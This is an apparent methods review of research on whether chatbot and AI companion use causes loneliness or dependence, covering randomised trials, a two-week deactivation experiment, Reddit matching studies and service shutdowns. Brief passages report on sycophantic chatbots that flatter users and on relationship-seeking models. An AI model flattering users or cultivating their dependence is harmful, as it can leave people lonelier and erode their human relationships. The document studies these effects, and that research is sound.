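| Bad month | 10 | 11 | +0.6 |
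| Average | 100 | 5.6 | +0.06 |

The two conditions have identical averages, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of zero. But a regression on minutes gives 0.6/6 = 0.1 points more loneliness for every extra minute. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not help, because the bad month came later. Even if the chatbot comforted these people, so that their loneliness rose by only 0.4 points instead of 0.6, each extra minute would still seem to make people 0.07 points lonelier.

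Phang and colleagues found a weak link between having less social contact at the start of the trial and using ChatGPT for longer, which is some evidence that people's circumstances affected how long they used it.

The correlation may still be partly causal, but the trial can neither confirm this nor rule it out. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that Fang warned against concluding that more use will necessarily do harm. A trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty would give a better answer, even if many people ignored the instruction.

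### A chatbot compared with something else

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers running trials that assign people to a chatbot or to another activity have to choose what to compare chatbot use with.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, earned bonuses for regular use and completed the task on 6.6 days a week on average. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broad measure of how people feel about their relationships and daily lives.

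This result is weaker than it may seem. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. A simple comparison of these groups has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers also asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which was sensible but discouraged the kind of conversation in which people might come to rely on a chatbot.

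The Replika group did report more desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions were not limited to people, so some participants may have wanted to talk to Replika.

The paper's main conclusion is that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect, usually a good one, on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano see this perception as a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's social lives. However, they did not assign participants to see Replika as humanlike, so the correlation may arise because people who are warm towards everyone both attribute feelings to a chatbot and give generous answers about its influence.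 Seeing the chatbot as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the separate social health scale, which suggests that this perception affected people's opinions of the chatbot more than their social lives.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot called Sam with keeping a journal and with texting a stranger, in a two-week trial of first-year students. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness and probably worse than texting a stranger. The journal is the more relevant comparison if chatbots mostly fill time that people would have spent alone, and the stranger is more relevant if chatbots replace conversations with people.

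Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and that a chatbot offers no chance to do so. The trial did not vary the chance to give support separately, and a human partner differs from Sam in many other ways, such as being someone you might meet on campus. According to UBC Psychology, the researchers caution that the results do not show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as elderly adults, might benefit more than students, who have plenty of chances to meet others.

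Researchers can also vary the chatbot's character. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) does this with relationship-seeking models, which act as if they want a bond with the user. A steering vector adjusts a trait inside a model to a chosen strength, so researchers can assign a "dose" of the trait rather than a number of minutes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) studies chatbots that flatter people and agree with them too readily.

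Zhao and colleagues cite both studies as finding limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being over a few weeks. But a general well-being scale may be a poor way to detect the effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' title, because someone could start to find friends tiring to talk to and still say they are satisfied with life.

### Two weeks without AI

Trials that assign people to use a chatbot provide little evidence about people who have used one for years. A deactivation experiment, which randomly assigns existing users to stop for a time, is better suited to studying them. Zhao and colleagues ran one between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any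 device.

All the effects below are in standard deviations of the scores before the trial.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 |
| Social interactions a day, from daily questionnaires | 0.15 |
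| Time spent socialising, from daily questionnaires | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Time spent working, from daily questionnaires | −0.05 (not significant) |

In the daily questionnaires, the gaps in interactions and in time spent socialising both widened over the two weeks. Some participants described how this happened. In 7.7% of the written answers about their social lives, people in the 14-day group mentioned turning to a person for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In 42.3% of the answers, they reported little or no change.

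An effect of −0.10 is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The estimate is also imprecise. If the test was two-sided, the p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 and a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01.

Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but the trial was still small for the effect it found. With a standard error of 0.045, only estimates beyond about 0.09 in either direction are significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial would have had a one in five chance of a significant result, and any significant result in the right direction would have overstated the effect by at least three quarters.

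The larger figure two weeks later suggests that the effect did not disappear as soon as people went back to AI. It does not show that the benefit grew, because it comes from a different model and from the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey, and its interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.03.

For research on AI companionship, the trial's most important limit is that 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore estimates the effect of losing a practical tool, which tells us little about the effect of losing a companion. Someone who can no longer use ChatGPT to debug a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, whereas someone who loses the companion they talk to every night might be lonelier for weeks.

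Recruitment makes this problem worse, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to do without a chatbot would probably have declined, so the trial likely excluded many of the most reliant users.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people and answer accordingly. The control group gave up AI for one day, which was meant to reduce this problem, but one day is unlikely to create the same expectations as two weeks.

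The follow-up survey offers a partial check on such expectations. People in the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did (−0.43), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. People in the 14-day group may have understated their use, but the estimate from the records (−0.11 for time, standard error about 0.45) is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the one reported.

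In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether socialising explained the fall in loneliness. Time spent socialising halfway through the study accounted for −0.025 of the effect of abstention on loneliness at the end, and satisfaction with social life, in a separate model, for −0.054. They assigned abstention but not socialising, so a participant who made a new friend in the first week would socialise more and become less lonely regardless of AI use.

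### Why longer-standing users may respond more

Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account longer. Each additional standard deviation of account age was associated with a further reduction of 0.11. Daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect (0.002). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so going without it changes more in their lives.

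That is possible, but the trial did not assign account age. The comparison between 14 days and one day is randomised among people with old accounts and among people with new ones. But comparing the effects in these two groups means comparing different people, and early adopters who stayed may respond differently for reasons unrelated to their length of use.

Suppose giving up AI reduces loneliness by 0.25 among people who work alone, because they start asking other people for help, and has no effect on anyone else. If 20% of newer users and 60% of longer-standing users work alone, the average effects are 0.20 × −0.25 = −0.05 and 0.60 × −0.25 = −0.15. The longer-standing users benefit three times as much on average, even though years of use haven't changed any of them. More of them might work alone because freelancers took up ChatGPT early, or because people with colleagues nearby tend to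 lose interest in it.

Adjusting for working arrangements, age and occupation would help only with the differences that researchers measure. A better design would recruit people when they open their accounts and randomly assign each of them a date for their two-week break, say after two months or after twelve. The two groups would then contain the same kinds of people at the start. The researchers would need to keep in touch with people who stopped using AI before their break was due, since leaving them out would limit the later group to long-term users.

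If time spent with AI displaced time with people minute for minute, those who used it most should have gained most from stopping. They did not, but this is weak evidence because daily time was self-reported and everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

### People who ignore their assignment

Some people assigned to give up AI will use it anyway. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned group, whatever they did. It estimates the effect of being told and paid to stop, which is useful to anyone thinking of recommending a break.

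Leaving out the people who didn't follow their assignment brings selection back. Suppose that giving up AI has no effect, but 19% of the abstaining group keep using it and are 0.5 standard deviations lonelier than the rest. Without them, the abstaining group will look 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, which is almost exactly the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Their main analysis avoids this error by keeping people in their assigned groups.

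Researchers who want the effect of stopping itself can estimate the complier effect, also called the local average treatment effect. Compliers are people who abstain if assigned to and would not otherwise. If assignment does nothing for the others, the effect on the whole group is the effect on compliers diluted by everyone else, and dividing by the share of compliers undoes the dilution. Among people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% followed the rules throughout, so a rough estimate is

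−0.10 / 0.81 = −0.12.

This calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody in the control group gave up AI for the two weeks. If 3% did, the share of compliers would be 0.81 − 0.03 = 0.78 and the estimate would be −0.13. The calculation also assumes that no participant would give up AI if assigned to the control group but keep using it if told to stop.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that assignment affects loneliness only through full compliance. Zhao and colleagues counted someone as non-compliant after one detected message or admitted use, and a person who slipped once in 14 days may have benefited almost as much as someone who abstained fully. If non-compliant participants got half the benefit on average, the effect of full abstention would be −0.10 / (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5) = −0.11. The payments could also have affected loneliness directly, since people in the 14-day group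 could earn $80 for complying and those in the control group only $5.71.

The 81% may also be too high. It leaves out people who dropped out before the final survey, some of whom may have left because they had gone back to AI. If none of them complied, the share would be 214 of 306, or 70%, and the estimate would be −0.14. The browser extension could check only ChatGPT accounts, so it would also have missed anyone who used a different assistant on their phone and didn't report it. Because non-compliance was so low, these changes matter little, and they are far smaller than the uncertainty in the −0.10 itself.

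The same division can be applied to the MIT and OpenAI trial. Assignment to the engaging voice instead of text raised use by 1.8 minutes a day. If voice affected loneliness only by raising use, dividing the difference in loneliness by 1.8 would give the effect of one extra minute a day. But the voice itself could make people feel more or less lonely, so the assumption may not hold. Even if it did, the margin of error would be about 0.03 points per minute, or 0.3 points for ten extra minutes a day, which is too wide to be useful on a scale from 1 to 4.

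### When one group loses more people

Dropout can undo the similarity between groups that random assignment creates. In the deactivation experiment, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The more demanding condition lost fewer participants, contrary to the usual expectation, perhaps because those in the 14-day group had much more money at stake.

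A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone who would have stayed in the control group would also have stayed in the 14-day group. Then 11.7 / 85.9 = 14% of those who finished in the 14-day group did so only because of their assignment. If their loneliness fell by 0.5 standard deviations more than the others' for unrelated reasons, they would lower the group's average by 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07, which is most of the effect. If it fell by 0.2 more, they would lower the average by only 0.03.

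Dropout could account for part of the result but probably not all of it, because a gap of 0.5 would be surprising. The main analysis also includes surveys that people completed before dropping out, which reduces the problem. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out. But neither method can correct for people who stopped responding because of a sudden lonely spell.

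Dropout was more even in the Replika trial, where 87% of those assigned to the chatbot finished, compared with 83% of those assigned to word games. The similar rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that the groups remained comparable, because people who get bored with a chatbot may differ from those who get bored with word games. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only those who finished, as they had planned in advance.

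### Attachment, habit and reliance in the trials

Several of these trials measured something close to reliance. The table includes a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues. According to Guingrich and Graziano, 89 participants had daily social or emotional conversations with a chatbot and 60 used AI as usual.

| Trial | What the researchers assigned | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Emotional dependence and problematic use | No significant effects in the revised abstract, though slightly lower with personal prompts |
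| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Carrying on after the trial | 22% with Replika, 62% with word games |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Carrying on after the trial | Most common with a student, then the chatbot, then the journal |
| Chandra and colleagues | Daily social or emotional chats, or normal use | Attachment and dependency | Attachment rose in the chatbot group; dependency did not |
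| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI or one day | Problematic use two weeks later | −0.12, not significant |

None of these results suggests that a few minutes a day with a chatbot soon makes most people dependent. Four weeks after the Replika trial, only 6 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered were still using it, compared with 26 of 65 still playing word games. Continued use is a sign of habit but does not necessarily show dependence, since many people do a daily crossword without relying on it. The six who kept using Replika may matter more than the average, but the trial was too small to study them.

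Attachment rose in one group in Chandra and colleagues' experiment, but researchers can't attribute the rise to the assignment without comparing it with the other group. People may also become attached to a chatbot without consulting it about their decisions. The MIT and OpenAI trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so its baseline included any dependence that developed during that week.

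To test whether heavy use causes personal, reflective reliance, researchers would need to assign the amount of use and measure where people turn for help with decisions. A companion app could take people who already talk to it for an hour a day and randomly limit some of them to ten minutes a day for three months. Researchers could then lift the limit and measure everyone's reliance two weeks later. Participants should also report their use of other chatbots, since some would switch to them.

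It would be hard to justify telling lonely new users to spend an hour a day with a chatbot. An app could instead randomly give new users a larger or smaller free daily allowance. If the larger allowance raised average use from 15 to 35 minutes a day and reliance by 0.2 points, the effect among people whose use responded would be 0.2/20 = 0.01 points per daily minute, provided the allowance affected reliance only through minutes of use.

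Such trials would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group. Adjusting for a starting score that correlates at 0.7 with the final one reduces this to about 800. If a fifth of participants evaded the limit, the effect on the whole group would shrink by a fifth, and the number needed in each group would rise to about 1,250.

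## Using matched comparisons and service changes when randomising is impossible

Trials of companion chatbots have lasted weeks, and nobody could randomly assign people to use one for years. To study long-term effects, researchers have to work with choices people made themselves. They can compare companion users with non-users who closely resemble them, or study periods when a company or regulator changed many people's access at once.

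### Matching and difference-in-differences

Suppose 100 people start using a companion app and 1,000 do not. A year later, the users average 42 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, and the others average 30. The 12-point gap shrinks if we compare users with non-users who wrote about being lonely about as often before anyone started.

| Earlier writing | Companion users | Their later loneliness | Non-users | Their later loneliness |
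|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often lonely | 60 | 50 | 100 | 48 |
| Rarely lonely | 40 | 30 | 900 | 28 |
| Everyone | 100 | 42 | 1,000 | 30 |

The gap is only 2 points within each of the first two rows. The other 10 points exist because people who were already lonely were more likely to start. Matching means comparing people within rows like these and averaging the results.

Real people differ in hundreds of ways, so researchers rarely find two who match on everything. Instead, they estimate each person's propensity score, the chance that someone with those earlier characteristics would become a user. In this example, the score is 60/160 = 38% for the often lonely and 40/940 = 4% for the rarely lonely. If the model behind the score is accurate, comparing users and non-users with similar scores balances the characteristics used to estimate it. The two groups may still differ in characteristics that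 nobody recorded.

Difference-in-differences deals with some of these by comparing changes instead of levels. The figures in the next example are the share of people's posts that express loneliness.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Matched non-users | 3.0% | 3.5% | +0.5 points |

The estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 percentage point. The subtraction removes the first-year gap between the groups, whatever caused it, and the effect of anything that raised both groups equally.

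This estimate is right only if the users' share would also have risen by 0.5 points without the app. This is called the parallel trends assumption. If many users were going through break-ups and their share would have risen by 1.3 points anyway, the app added only 0.2 points. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the app, but they can check whether the two groups' shares were changing at the same rate before anyone started using it.

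### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025, since revised). They searched the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025 and identified 3,451 active users by the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep". They took each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start date, and collected what that person wrote across Reddit for a year before and a year after.

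The team compared Replika users with three groups of Reddit users: people in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people in general forums about films and cute animals. The team based the propensity score on how much people posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress in the first year. After the team dropped people without close counterparts, 1,984 Replika users (57%) remained, so the results describe only those who most resembled other Reddit users.

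Automated classifiers estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The table shows the relative difference between matched groups, followed in brackets by the difference-in-differences estimate, apparently in percentage points.

| Language | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
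| Loneliness | 91% (0.58) | 106% (0.58) | 63% (0.44) |
| Suicidal thoughts | 52% (1.39) | 28% (0.95) | 38% (0.61) |
| Depression | 6% (1.28) | −5%, not significant (1.83) | 15% (1.67) |

The 91% relative difference is an absolute difference of 0.58 percentage points, or about one extra lonely post in every 170. For depression, the two methods give differences from voice assistant users in opposite directions.

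Most of the difference in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues also list a mean difference for each group on its own, presumably its change from the first year to the second. For loneliness, it is 0.03 among Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 in the other groups. Replika users' language hardly changed, in other words, while other people's became less lonely. (For suicidal thoughts, Replika users' own figure did rise, by 0.12.)

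Replika may have kept its users from becoming less lonely as the comparison group did, but regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Suppose Replika users usually express loneliness in 4% of their posts and other people in 2%. Researchers match the Replika users with other people who reached 4% in the first year, some of whom were having an unusually bad year. If the matched group then falls back to 3% while Replika users stay at 4%, the estimated effect is 0 − (−1) = 1 percentage point, even though Replika had no effect.

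People may also start using a companion because their lives are getting worse. Aalto University's news release about the study, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, reports that the 18 companion users interviewed for it had often turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. Matching on a year of past posts can miss this. Suppose a woman expresses loneliness in 2% of her posts for eleven months and 14% in the twelfth, when her partner leaves. Her average is 3%, so the matching may pair her with someone who was at 3% all year. Her next year will probably be lonelier than that person's, whether or not she uses Replika.

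Yuan and colleagues plotted the groups' language over the year before the start date and saw no systematic divergence. This is somewhat reassuring, but they judged smoothed curves by eye, and smoothing can flatten a jump in the last few weeks. They acknowledge that life events may have influenced the results and that the study cannot establish causality. A stronger check would also match people on their final month, or compare new Replika users with people who started six months later.

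The start date is also a problem, because it marks when someone first posted about Replika, not when they first used it. Someone who used it for a year before posting was already using it throughout the "before" year. Others may have posted for the first time because something went wrong. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that posts in its forums then rose from 93 to 374 a day. That month falls within the period Yuan and colleagues searched, so some of their start dates may mark the loss of a companion. They could test this by leaving out people who first posted in the weeks after the change.

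By definition, nobody posted in a Replika forum during their "before" year. If the "after" year includes those forums, a change of topic could look like a change of mood. Suppose someone expresses loneliness in 2% of their posts elsewhere, then starts writing 10% of their posts in a Replika forum, where the figure is 8%. Their overall share rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. That 0.6-point rise is as large as the published estimates for loneliness. An analysis without the Replika forums would show how much the change of topic affects those estimates.

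Finally, the classifiers detect language and do not diagnose anyone. They were about 90% accurate in tests, but when something is rare, most of the posts that even a good classifier flags are false alarms. If 1% of posts express suicidal thoughts and the classifier is right about 90% of posts of either kind, it will flag 10.8% of posts, and one in twelve of those will be genuine. False alarms cancel out in a comparison of changes if they stay equally common, but a new topic can make them more frequent. Yuan and colleagues describe the measures as suitable for populations, not individuals.

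The three comparison groups make a general interest in AI an unlikely explanation. The study gives reasonable evidence that people who begin posting about Replika later express more distress than apparently similar people, but weak evidence that Replika is the reason. Aalto University calls the work "causal" but also says it gives no definitive answer about benefit or harm.

### The arrival of Facebook at US colleges

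A comparison is more convincing when someone else decides when people get access. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. Students needed an email address from a college that had access, so a lonely student could not join early. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a national student health survey. Their basic model is

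poor mental health = college + survey wave + β × (Facebook available) + student characteristics + error.

The college term removes lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-wave term removes changes that affected students everywhere. β measures how much more mental health worsened at colleges where Facebook arrived than at colleges where its status did not change. The estimate was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

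Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. A constant difference like this would not bias the estimate, but a difference in trends would. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived, and the estimate was still 0.077 when they allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey and found that longer exposure to Facebook went with worse mental health. In spring 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had been exposed for more than three semesters and a freshman for one. This comparison does not require different colleges to follow parallel trends.

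They also asked whether Facebook had only made students more willing to admit to problems, a question that also applies to Reddit posts. Students skipped no fewer sensitive questions after Facebook arrived and reported no more of other stigmatised experiences, which counts against that explanation. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog that is critical of most research in this area, describes the study as one of a few whose designs may permit causal conclusions.

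When a chatbot service reaches colleges at different times, comparing them can give misleading estimates, because the effects of use may build up. Suppose access raises loneliness by 0.05 in the first term and by 0.15 in total by the second. If an analyst compares a college in its first term with one moving from its first to its second, the estimate is 0.05 − (0.15 − 0.05) = −0.05, and the service appears to reduce loneliness. Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by also using newer methods that never treat colleges with access as the comparison group.

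A chatbot company could create similar conditions by releasing a feature, such as long-term memory, in some regions months before others. Researchers would need to follow users, because population surveys would detect little. About 85% of students joined Facebook, so if Facebook affected only those who joined, an average effect of 0.085 across all students implies an effect of about 0.085/0.85 = 0.10 on each user. A companion with the same effect on each user, but used by 5% of people, would shift the population average by only 0.005.

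### When a service changes or disappears

Most natural experiments involving existing companions are of a different kind, in which users suddenly lose something. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened, and used other Reddit forums as controls for wider changes. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and intense grief rose immediately when the disruptions began.

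The average probably overstates how strongly people react to a typical change. Do and colleagues included an event only if a companion disappeared completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. They did this to exclude routine updates, but it also excludes substantial changes that nobody minded.

Replika is the best-documented case of a service change. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 forum posts from January and February. Mentions of mental health problems rose from 4 posts (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a fall of 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season is an unlikely explanation.

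Comparing posts from before and after the change can't show how many users became distressed, because many more people may have started posting. About 25% of posts were negative before the change and 38% after it. If the original 93 posts a day had stayed 25% negative, and 42% of the 281 extra posts were negative, the overall share would still be 38%. Following the same people over time would show whether they became more negative or whether the change came from new people posting. De Freitas and colleagues say that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

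The way Replika restored the feature allows another comparison. On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. People who joined in the last days of January should be much like those who joined in the first two days of February, but only the January group could go back. With company records, researchers could estimate the effect of that option on new users, but they would learn little about people who had spent years with a companion.

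Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, and the restriction took effect on 25 November. Researchers could compare users just below 18 with users just above it. Eighteen-year-olds also differ because many are leaving school, so researchers would need to measure how much the gap in outcomes between the two groups changed after the restriction. Each 17-year-old also regains access on turning 18, and the timing of that birthday is unrelated to events such as a quarrel or a bad week.

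Evasion would make the effect look smaller in both comparisons, as non-compliance does in a trial. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the age checks as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in. The advance notice also complicates the comparisons, since some teenagers may have left or become upset before November.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users after protests. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), developers' access ended in February 2026. Researchers could use these changes to study how a model's manner affects people, but not what happens when people stop using AI, because those who lost GPT-4o could still use another chatbot. Comparing paying with free users would be risky, because people who were attached to GPT-4o had a reason to pay.

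*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August switch as a natural experiment and reports that 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones expressed attachment. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), the figure was 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Both studies describe only people who posted. To estimate an effect on well-being, researchers would need to measure the same users before and after the switch and include a comparison group.

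Researchers could use outages to study the narrower question of whether regular users call a friend, open another chatbot or wait when a companion app fails for a few hours one evening. An experience-sampling study already under way could compare that evening with the same evening in other weeks. Heavy demand can cause outages, so researchers should check that the failure did not coincide with something that also affected users' moods. There seem to be no studies of this kind on companionship yet. The nearest precedent is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell sharply but briefly, because they found ways around the block.

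### Why the effect of loss is not the effect of use in reverse

Suppose a man would score 50 for loneliness if he had never used an AI companion. After two years with one, he scores 55. The company shuts it down, he grieves, and his score rises to 65 before settling at 52 some months later. A study of the first few weeks after the shutdown would correctly find that losing the companion made him 10 points lonelier. If the researchers concluded that using it had made him 10 points less lonely, they would get the direction of the effect wrong, because using it had made him 5 points lonelier.

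The way a service ends also matters. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction was about to end. The same use ended in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it ended. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning was 51 among those whose companion turned cold, 39 among those who could then restore the old version, and 8 among those whose companion stayed the same. These are predictions about an imagined loss, but they suggest that being able to restore the old version softens it.

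Users also resent losing the choice. One GPT-4o user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A teenager quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) could no longer use a companion app to manage their mental health because of their age. By contrast, the participants Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned to two weeks without AI had agreed to stop and knew they could return.

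Researchers who study a shutdown should follow people for many months and measure grief separately from loneliness. They should also record whether people replaced the companion, since someone who rebuilds it on another app within a week has barely stopped using one. Even then, studying a shutdown can show only the effect of stopping use, not of starting it.

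## Deciding what claim about harm the evidence supports

People who say heavy chatbot use is harmful may mean any of four things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users are worse off than other people | A survey of a representative sample, with a stated cut-off for heavy use | Posts by people who chose to write about a bad experience |
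| Use makes the average user worse off | A trial that randomly assigns the amount of use, or a good natural experiment | A one-off survey of any size, or a trial that assigned something else, such as voice or text |
| Use seriously harms some users | Rates of serious outcomes with more and less use, in a large sample or among vulnerable people | An average effect, or case reports alone |
| Use harmed this person | That person's history, including their chats and other possible causes | An average or a rate alone |

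Panel studies and matched comparisons can also support the claim about average users, but only if their assumptions about how people differ are right. Even the claim that heavy users are worse off can be wrong for some groups. In the Character.AI survey, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being among people who had not come for companionship.

Suppose a large trial randomly assigns people to an hour or ten minutes a day with a chatbot. After three months, 12% of the hour-a-day group and 10% of the ten-minute group are severely lonely. Leaving chance aside, at least 2 in every 100 people became severely lonely because of the extra use. The number may be higher, because the rates would be the same if the extra use had made 5 in 100 people severely lonely and prevented severe loneliness in 3 others.

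For a severely lonely person in the hour-a-day group, the chance that the extra use was responsible is at least 2/12, or 17%, and in the second version it is 5/12, or 42%. Saying more would require evidence about that person's life, such as whether they were already withdrawing from friends before they began using the chatbot and whether they recovered when they used it less. A court deciding whether a chatbot harmed a particular teenager needs this kind of evidence, because a finding that the average adult comes to no harm would not settle the case.

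Rare, serious harm is difficult to establish or rule out. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, write that intensive use may destabilise some vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. They draw on early clinical observations, which cannot show how common this is or whether the same people would have become ill anyway. If 1 in 5,000 adults has a first psychotic episode each year, then about 2,000 of a service's 10 million adult users would have one even if chatbots played no part. Researchers would need to compare the rate among heavy users with the rate among similar people who use chatbots less.

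A small trial with no serious harm is not very reassuring either. If none of 300 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300 is a standard approximation to the upper 95% limit). Among 10 million users, that would be 100,000 people.

### Why more reliance is not harm in itself

To show that reliance on a chatbot is harmful, researchers must connect it with an outcome that is bad in its own right, such as lasting distress, lost sleep, neglected work, less contact with other people or decisions the person regrets. For example, a widower who used to make every decision alone might now talk most of them over with a chatbot. He has become far more reliant, but if he makes better decisions and sees his friends as often as before, the change has probably helped him.

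*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships among the possible harms. It hypothesizes that these harms result from features such as the lack of a natural endpoint to a relationship with a companion. Autonomy is especially hard to measure. Someone who asks a chatbot about every decision but often overrules it still makes up their own mind, so counting consultations is not enough to measure autonomy. Researchers could also ask what people were inclined to do before consulting the chatbot, what they did and whether they later regretted it.

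Reliance on AI companions can be associated with both good and bad outcomes in the same people. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Those who relied on the apps too much tended to be lonelier and more afraid of social judgement, but they also reported more well-being from the AI relationship. A researcher who asked about only one of these outcomes could have presented reliance as simply bad or good.

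### Attachment, addiction and delegation

Researchers disagree about whether to call strong bonds with chatbots attachment or addiction. According to *AI in Psychotherapy*, the psychiatrist John Bowlby described attachment in 1969 as an emotional bond in which people seek to be near another person, feel distress when separated, feel safe in their presence and use them as a secure base from which to explore. Scales of AI dependence often measure signs of behavioural addiction instead. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists craving, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), loss of other interests and harm to other parts of life.

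Distress when a chatbot is unavailable could be separation distress or withdrawal, and wanting to return to it could be proximity-seeking or craving, so questions about missing the chatbot cannot distinguish attachment from addiction. A study can distinguish them by asking about the rest of the user's life, where the two accounts' predictions differ more clearly. A woman who uses a companion as a secure base should be more willing to go to a party where she knows nobody, while a woman who is addicted should be losing interest in parties.

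A third possibility, named in the title of another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, is that the user is just delegating. A programmer who feels helpless when ChatGPT is down may have no emotional bond with it. The review of mental health harms warns that some scales may confuse this functional dependence with emotional dependence, and that others measure strong attachment without measuring any signs of dependence. One study in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty in stopping, so a high score on a scale using that definition cannot distinguish addiction from attachment.

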